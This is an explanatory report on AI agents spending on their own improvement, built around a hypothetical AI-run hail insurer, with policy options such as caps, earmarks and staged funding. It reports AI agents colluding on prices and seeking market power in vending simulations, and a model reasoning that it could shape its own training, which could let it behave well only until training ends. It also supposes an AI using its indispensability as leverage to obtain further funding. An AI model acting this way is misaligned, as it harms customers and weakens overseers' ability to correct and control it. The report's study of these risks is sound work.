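In a competitive version from August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices, and that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. In an earlier simulation, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. This is a clear case of an agent seeking power to achieve its assigned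 goal, but the power was over a market, so it would not show up in the share of spending that goes to self-improvement.

The simulation charges agents for thinking, at $100 per million output tokens. A run can produce 60 million to 100 million tokens, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 if the agent pays for all of them. That is about as much as a leading model has left at the end of the year. The agent can use this spending to think more about immediate decisions, such as the day's prices, but has no way to buy a lasting upgrade.

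Andon's founders have considered letting models adapt their own instructions and tools before a test. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, they say current models are very bad at judging which tools they need. When asked to equip themselves for something like a vending business, models tend to build an elaborate inventory system all at once instead of starting small and improving it. If the insurer's AI systems did the same, then even if the systems were completely loyal, the self-improvement share would be high because of poor engineering.

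### Agents that pay for their own computing

In some projects, agents are told to earn the money that keeps them running. *Automaton*, by AI Explorer, describes software from Conway Research that lets agents earn cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing and copy themselves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that an agent able to buy computing with its earnings would no longer depend on any one user.

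The owner of an AI agent called Earendel gave it $50 and told it to earn $750 for its own computer. According to *I gave my AI agent $50 and told it to buy its*, the agent made $3.55 on its first day by selling a collection of prompts and eventually reached its goal.

These agents invest in themselves only because someone told them to or because they would otherwise shut down. Paying for enough computing to keep running is upkeep. It becomes self-improvement when the agent buys more than its work requires, but an auditor can't make that comparison for an agent with no commissioned work.

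### Systems built to improve themselves

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, favoring those that score well and have few descendants.
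2. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature.
4. The system tests the new version and archives it if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. A run cost about $22,000, roughly 0.3% of the $8 million that the hail insurer spends on handling claims. A similar run would therefore pay for itself within a year if it cut that spending by the same percentage.

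The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. The gain came from better editing tools, better handling of long inputs and having the agent review its own work. All of the computing was inference, so monitoring for training would not have detected any.

The gains were also narrow. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the original system on two other jobs, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Its median score was zero on both until they adapted it by hand. They then built a version that can also rewrite its self-improvement procedure. It predicted 71% of the paper decisions correctly, up from zero, although part of that gain came from learning to answer in the right format.

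A run of 100 rounds used about 83.6 million tokens, of which 33 million went to modifying the agents. Most of the rest presumably went to testing them. An organization that counted only the modifications would report 39% of the tokens as self-improvement, but the correct figure is 100% because the tests guide the modifications.

Later systems aim to achieve more per dollar. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that a run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) compared four ways of using the same 146 million tokens on coding agents, and the best beat the others by only 2.9% to 3.9%.

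Google has such a system, called AlphaEvolve. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each one, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. It also sped up an operation used to train Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. The recovered capacity is worth a great deal to Google, but at the hail insurer, 0.7% of the compute budget would be $42,000 a year. The recovered capacity is also a joint benefit, since Google can use it to serve customers or to train the next Gemini.

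Smaller experiments are now easy to run. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a system called autoresearch, which made 20 changes to how a small language model was trained and sped up the training by 11%, according to Fortune (2026). Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, ran it overnight on an internal model and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments.

In all of these projects, people decided what to improve and when to stop. The agents in *Hyperagents* have access to the number of rounds remaining, but the researchers set the total. A system called Live-SWE-Agent comes closer to choosing for itself, because it develops its own tools while it works on a software problem, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). It can therefore spend effort on a tool that it could have spent on the problem, but no client is waiting for that effort.

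### When a model considers its own training

An AI system might also influence its own development without spending anything. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will shape future models (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). The model does this unprompted, even on tasks that don't mention training. For example, it may reason that if it misbehaves now, training could make the behavior more likely later.

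In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted. But a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the model developed the habit during reinforcement learning, by trying to work out what would earn a reward.

If the insurer trained its next model on letters the current one had written to farmers, the current model could influence its successor's behavior through how it wrote them, without changing any line of the budget. The self-improvement share measures how much an organization spends on improving its AI, so it can't be used to tell who decides what that AI becomes.

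### An experiment with a real choice

Trials in which AI agents run businesses rarely let them spend money on improving themselves, and few self-improvement trials include a client who would be worse off as a result. An experiment could combine the two by giving an agent a single budget for running the business and improving itself, then varying how much the client benefits from the improvement.

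Suppose an agent settles hail claims for ten months with a budget of 100 a month, and each claim costs 1 to settle. It may spend 50 once on upgrading itself, which makes claims cheaper to settle from the following month. Without the upgrade, it can settle 1,000 claims in total. The table shows how many it can settle if it buys the upgrade in the first month.

| Reduction in cost per claim | Claims settled with the upgrade | Best choice for the client |
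|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | Don't buy |
| 5% | 997 | Don't buy |
| 20% | 1,175 | Buy |

At 20%, the upgrade is worth buying up to the seventh month and breaks even in the eighth. Buying it in the ninth month leaves the client 25 claims worse off. A loyal agent's spending on upgrades should therefore follow the client's payoff and stop as the contract nears its end.

An agent that buys a useless upgrade might be bad at arithmetic. To check, the researchers could offer other agents an equally useless purchase, a better camera drone, with the same price and the same effect on costs. If agents often buy the upgrade but rarely the drone, they probably favor their own capability. A third version could offer an upgrade that improves planning and negotiation as well as claims. If agents prefer it to a cheaper upgrade that helps the client just as much, they are paying for skills that the client didn't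 request.

In some runs, the agent should have to estimate the saving itself. That would show whether it exaggerates the benefits of its own upgrades.

The upgrade should be real, such as access to a stronger model, because an agent may treat an imaginary upgrade as part of a game. The researchers could still control how much the upgrade helps by choosing the claims. For example, the stronger model adds nothing on easy claims if the weaker model already settles them all correctly at no greater cost.

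Five runs per model, as in Vending-Bench 2, would be too few. If agents bought the useless drone in 10% of runs and the useless upgrade in 30%, it would take about 60 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

A model might also choose the loyal option because it recognizes the test, or because it expects its choice to influence its training. The researchers could make the choice less conspicuous by listing it among ordinary expenses such as rent and insurance. They could then repeat the experiment in a real business. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, already has a corporate card, so Andon Labs could add a memory upgrade to the things it may buy.

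Even a clear result for one agent might not apply to an organization of many agents. Another version of the experiment could have one agent handle claims, a second develop the AI, and a third divide the budget between them. If the third agent ran on the same model as the other two, the experiment would also test whether it approves upgrades as readily as Seymour Cash approved refunds.

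## How spending caps, earmarks and staged funding have worked

Nobody has run such an experiment yet, but legislatures, regulators and investors have for decades limited how people divide similar budgets. Some set a cap, the largest share or amount that an organization may spend on something. Others use an earmark, which restricts money to a stated purpose, or pay in tranches, instalments that the funder releases when the organization meets stated conditions. The farmers could apply any of these to the hail insurer's spending on its own AI.

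### A percentage cap on laboratories' own research

The closest human equivalent is probably "laboratory directed" research at the 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy. The laboratories add a charge to the cost of research commissioned by the department and other clients, and spend that money on projects their own scientists propose. This is partly meant to keep the laboratories capable by attracting good staff and starting work in new fields.

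The current law, in the U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* (2025), generally caps this research at 6% of the money the Department of Energy provides to its laboratories. For the three laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, the law sets a minimum of 5% and a maximum of 7%. According to the department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026), the laboratories spent $1.01 billion on this research, or 4.25% of their cost base. The rate ranged from 0.74% at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory to 5.92% at Lawrence Livermore.

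Organizations therefore don't always spend up to a cap. The laboratories may spend less than their cap allows because the charge makes them more expensive to their clients, and because the department has to approve each project before work starts.

The cap hasn't limited the dollar amount, though. GAO's *Federal Research* (2016) gives a rate of about 4.2% for 2015, almost the same as in 2025. Spending in 2015 was $542 million, and it had nearly doubled by 2025 because the laboratories' budgets grew. If the farmers are worried about how capable the insurer is becoming, a percentage cap alone won't help them much.

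The effect of the cap also depends on what counts toward it. The Department of Energy's *Legislative History* shows that Congress wanted the laboratories to charge overhead to their own research, as they did to other work. Congress raised the cap from 6% to 8% for 2006 so that the research wouldn't shrink. In 2014 it cut the cap back to 6%, with overhead still included. Physics Today reported a review commission's estimate that the cap would have to be 10% to leave 6% for research after overhead. By the same ratio, a 6% cap left 3.6% for research. Congress has since banned the weapons laboratories from using this money for general overhead.

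A congressional committee also complained that laboratory directors could pool defense and non-defense money "at will". Other agencies that hired the laboratories had to acknowledge that the research benefited them and was consistent with the laws that provided their funds. Only a little more than half said they could reliably certify this, but most signed anyway because they saw no real alternative.

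By law, the Department of Homeland Security has stronger protection. A 2002 law lets it pay for the laboratories' own research only if the research supports its missions. The Department of Energy checks this by dividing clients into defense, non-defense and homeland security, and comparing what each group paid with the cost of projects relevant to it. But one project can be relevant to all three groups, so a $3 million project can justify $9 million in contributions if it is counted in full for each.

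It is hard to tell what the research achieves. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LDRD Performance Metrics* credits it with supporting 37% of scientific papers and half of patents in 2025 at the weapons laboratories and the Nevada nuclear site, where it took about 5.4% of costs. This comparison may exaggerate the program's return, because much of the other work at these sites is secret or isn't meant to produce papers. The support can also be small. In 2015, the program paid for at least an hour of work by 16.2% of the weapons laboratories' staff, but for most of the working time of only 3.6%.

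Individual projects are better evidence. Institute for Progress' *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025) describes a 2008 grant at Lawrence Berkeley for research on CRISPR, a bacterial immune system. Jennifer Doudna, one of the scientists on the project, later won a Nobel Prize for turning CRISPR into a tool for editing genes. The institute, a think tank, wants Congress to raise the cap. The DOE Lab Commission (2015) also recommended letting the laboratories spend more, arguing that they need this money to adapt and enter new fields. If a client pays only for commissioned work, its supplier may eventually be unable to take on new kinds of work.

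### Defense contractors' choice of projects

US defense contractors also choose research projects themselves and recover part of the cost through overhead on government contracts. According to GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2020), the Department of Defense reimburses them about $4 billion to $5 billion a year. The payments grew about 12% a year from 2014 to 2018, more than twice as fast as the department's science and technology budget.

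The main limit is on a project's purpose. Large contractors' projects must be of "potential interest" to the department, which excludes very little. GAO compared all 2,242 projects completed in 2018 with the department's ten modernization priorities and found that 38% matched. Defense One's *Pentagon, Defense Contractors Are Out Of Step On Tech Innovation, GAO Finds* (2020) described this as 40% of research dollars, but GAO counted projects, not dollars, because the cost data weren't reliable enough. The share of dollars could be quite different. For example, if the matching projects cost three times as much as the others on average, they would account for 65% of the spending.

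The other 62% of projects may still have been worthwhile. The Lexington Institute, a think tank that receives money from defense contractors, objects that the priorities didn't exist when the projects began and that GAO left out secret research. It also argues that closer alignment could undermine the point of independent research, which is to use expertise the government may lack. Contractors already have a reason to research what the department might buy, since it is often their main customer.

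In 2016, the department tried to get more control by requiring large contractors to discuss each project with a defense official before starting it, or they couldn't recover the cost. Contractors complained about the burden, and the department dropped the requirement in 2018. Meanwhile, Congress decided that a contractor's chief executive should judge whether the research would advance the department's needs. The equivalent at the hail insurer would be to let the AI decide whether the farmers need a better planning model.

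### Health insurers and the 80% rule

The best evidence on how organizations respond to a required spending ratio comes from American health insurance. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers must spend at least 80% of premiums on medical claims and improving the quality of care, or 85% for plans sold to large employers. The rest can go to administration, marketing and profit. An insurer subject to the 80% minimum that collects $100 in premiums and spends $79 on care must refund $1.

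*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had historically been below the minimum with those that already met it. After the rule took effect in 2011, the first group's medical claims rose by about 7% more than expected for individual policies. The estimate for employer policies was an imprecise 2%. Lawmakers had wanted lower premiums, but after a possible small drop in the first year, premiums were about what they would have been without the rule.

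An insurer with $79 in claims gains nothing from working to keep claims below $80, because it has to refund the saving. It can meet the minimum without any effort by negotiating less hard with hospitals.

Insurers could also relabel spending, since they can count quality-improvement programs as care. But those programs cost only about 1% of premiums, and Cicala and colleagues found that accounting adjustments were too small to explain the rise in claims. The researchers don't conclude that patients were worse off, because some of the money may have paid for better coverage.

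A 20% cap on the hail insurer's self-improvement share would create a similar incentive. The insurer now spends $8 million on handling claims and $2 million on improving its own AI. It could spend another $500,000 on its AI and stay at 20% by letting the cost of handling claims rise by $2 million. The farmers would pay $2.5 million more.

*Health Insurers' Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act* (Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe, 2020) also found that insurers both below and above the minimum managed their ratios toward it. So if the hail insurer would otherwise have spent 12% on its AI, a 20% cap might encourage it to spend more. *Accounting-Based Regulation* (Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk, 2018) estimated that about 14% of health insurers strategically overstated their estimates of spending on policyholders, which reduced refunds by hundreds of millions of dollars.

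An insurer that owns medical practices can also pay them generously, count the payment as care and keep the profit within the group. *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* (Arnold and Fulton, 2025) compared what insurers pay doctors at Optum, UnitedHealthcare's sister company, with what they pay other doctors. The ratio of Optum prices to non-Optum prices was 17% higher at UnitedHealthcare than at its competitors, and 61% higher where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the market.

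The company told Fierce Healthcare that it pays Optum in line with the market and that the study is wrong, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). A study of surgery centers that UnitedHealthcare owns, described in Becker's ASC Review's *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures*, found the opposite pattern, with UnitedHealthcare paying lower fees than rival insurers did. The higher prices for doctors are therefore a reason to investigate, but they don't prove that UnitedHealthcare is gaming the rule.

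The hail insurer could do something similar by setting up a subsidiary to read its photographs. If it paid the subsidiary $5 million for work that cost $4 million, the subsidiary could spend the other $1 million on training. The farmers would see $5 million spent on reading photographs, so they need the subsidiary's accounts as well.

The 80% rule still returns money to customers. *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026) reports that insurers had issued $14.4 billion in refunds since 2012 and expected to issue another $759 million in 2026. The calculation uses a three-year average, which the farmers should copy. A summer with little hail would reduce the cost of handling claims, and a one-year cap could then force the insurer to stop a useful training run.

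### Earmarks and interchangeable money

Since 1809, a general earmarking rule has required US federal agencies to spend each appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress made it. Because no law can list every expense, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) allows an unlisted one if it is logically related to the appropriation's purpose, no law forbids it, and no other appropriation covers it.

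The farmers benefit most from the requirement that no other appropriation covers the expense. The insurer could easily argue that better planning has a logical relationship to settling claims. But if the farmers' budget has a separate line for general capability, the insurer can't charge the planning model to the claims line, even if the capability line is empty and the claims line has money left over.

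Agencies still argue about how to label spending. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent about $43,000 on a soundproof phone booth for its administrator's office. The law required the agency to notify Congress before spending more than $5,000 to furnish or redecorate such an office. The EPA argued that the limit didn't apply because the booth was equipment for official calls. GAO, which is independent of the EPA, disagreed in 2018 and found that the agency had broken the law, but the booth had already been built.

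Even accurate labels don't prevent substitution. Suppose the farmers add $500,000 to the insurer's budget and earmark it for the photograph model, on which the insurer already spends $900,000. The insurer can spend the new money as instructed and move $500,000 of its existing photograph spending to planning. An auditor who traced every earmarked dollar would find nothing wrong, though spending on the photograph model would still be $900,000.

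*A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) found that governments that received foreign aid loans for agriculture, education or energy reduced their own spending in those areas, although loans for transport and communications did go to their stated purpose. Compute is probably even easier to redirect than aid, since a chip can switch from processing photographs to planning within minutes. The farmers should therefore require the insurer not to cut its own spending on photographs when they add to it.

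Earmarked money often has a deadline too. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that US federal purchasing in the last week of the financial year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Information technology projects from that week also had substantially lower quality ratings. An insurer with $300,000 of training money left in December might run experiments just to avoid losing it, so it should be able to carry the money over.

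### Paying in tranches

Venture capital investors usually fund a young company for a year or two, look at the results and then decide whether to provide more money. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 companies funded this way. Investors checked more often on companies in industries with heavy research spending and few tangible assets, where outsiders find it hard to judge progress and there is little to sell if the company fails.

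Companies that went public had received more money, in more rounds, than those that went bankrupt or were acquired. This fits the idea that investors used each round to drop weak companies, although good companies would probably have attracted more money under any system.

The benefit comes from being able to refuse. Suppose the planning model would cost $2 million, has a 40% chance of working, and would be worth $4 million to the farmers if it did. Paying for it all at once would lose $400,000 on average. But if a $500,000 trial would reveal whether the model is going to work, the farmers can pay the other $1.5 million only after a good result:

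expected gain = 40% × ($4 million − $1.5 million) − $0.5 million = $0.5 million

The project has become worth starting, even though neither its cost nor its chance of success has changed.

The order of the payments can decide whether a project gets finished. Suppose the insurer asks for $1.5 million first and $500,000 at the end. After the first payment, the farmers could learn that the finished model will be worth only $1 million. They should still pay the last $500,000, because it gets them a model worth twice that. An organization that wanted its projects to survive review would therefore put the expensive work first.

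The insurer could also tailor its work to the review. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) analyzes how entrepreneurs can improve short-term results to get the next round of funding, at the expense of the company's long-term prospects. If the farmers release money when the model passes a test, the insurer has a strong incentive to train for that test, which is another reason to keep the test's tasks secret.

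### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to earmark 20% of the compute it had secured by then for this work over the next four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The sources were anonymous, but their account is consistent with Leike's.

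The promise would have been difficult to enforce even with full access to OpenAI's records. According to Fortune, the team didn't know whether it would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. If the last was what OpenAI meant, it hadn't yet broken its promise when it closed the team. The 20% was also based on the company's compute in 2023, so it would be only 2% of the total once the company had ten times as much.

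This was a minimum for safety research, whereas the farmers would want a maximum for self-improvement. An equally vague maximum would be no easier to enforce. The Department of Energy publishes each laboratory's rate, and its finance officers certify that the laboratory is within the limit, but OpenAI's team had to rely on the company that was turning down its requests.

### Moving resources once a threshold is passed

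*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit that would apply only if automated AI research became dangerous. The report, also from the Institute for Progress, responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the ability to "pace" such research.

The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company passed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff out of that research. Those resources could go to serving customers and developing new applications, or to research that makes AI safer or society more resilient. The thresholds would depend on what AI can do or the harm it causes, not on how much a company spends. For example, a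 threshold might be an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.

Fist and colleagues don't think the current level of automation justifies using such a plan. But they want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines now because there may be little time later. The guidelines would cover how to move the resources and keep the companies commercially viable.

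Unlike a permanent cap, the idea costs a company little until the danger appears. But it has the same weaknesses as an earmark. A company that was going to double its customer service anyway could present the growth as compliance, so the government would need to know its plans beforehand. It is also hard to decide what counts as safety research. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots more useful.

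Someone would also have to check where the compute went. Fist and colleagues think the threat of legal action could be enough within the United States, but that an agreement between countries would need better verification technology. They write that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on that technology.

The farmers could adopt a small version of this plan. For example, if the insurer's planning score rose twice as fast as its claims score, the next year's $700,000 for the planning model would go to handling claims unless the farmers voted otherwise.

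### Which limit would suit the hail insurer

All of these limits can also do damage if they are too tight. Suppose a new claims model would cost $1.5 million to develop and save $2 million a year for 18 months before becoming obsolete. It would save $3 million in total, so a limit that blocked it would deprive the farmers of a $1.5 million gain.

- A cap of 10% would allow only $1 million of development in a $10 million budget. If the insurer can't build the model for that, the farmers lose the whole gain.
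- An earmark could cover only photographs, when half the saving would come from answering letters. If the photograph part alone costs $1 million, it saves $1.5 million and the gain falls to $500,000.
- Tranches could require three reviews of two months each. The model would then arrive six months late, and the farmers would lose $1 million of the savings.

The table compares the three for the insurer's ordinary budget.

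| Limit | Example | Best suited to | Easiest way around it | Main cost if too tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | At most 20% of the budget for self-improvement | Keeping total spending down | Making claims handling more expensive, or calling training upkeep | Rejects projects that would pay for themselves |
| Earmark | $900,000 only for the photograph model | Directing money to commissioned work | Withdrawing other money from the same work | Money can't follow a better idea |
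| Tranche | $500,000 for a trial of the planning model, more if it succeeds | Large projects with uncertain results | Training for the test, or doing the expensive work first | Delays and interrupted work |

The farmers would probably do best with a combination. They could earmark money for improvements they have asked for, such as the photograph model, and pay for any large training run in stages. The cap should apply only to general capability, since capping all self-improvement would also restrict work the farmers want.

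They should also set the cap in dollars, perhaps $700,000 a year. The insurer would then gain nothing by making claims more expensive to handle. The cap would need adjusting when the price of compute changes, but the farmers can check that price themselves. The insurer could still relabel projects, so an auditor should decide each project's category before it starts.

These controls work only if the farmers can refuse to release the money. The national laboratories' customers signed certificates they doubted because they had no alternative. If the insurer's newest model is the only one that can settle claims, its AI systems could say that without the next tranche there will be no payments after the next hailstorm. The farmers should keep an older model in working order, or a contract with another supplier, and occasionally have the backup settle a few hundred real claims.
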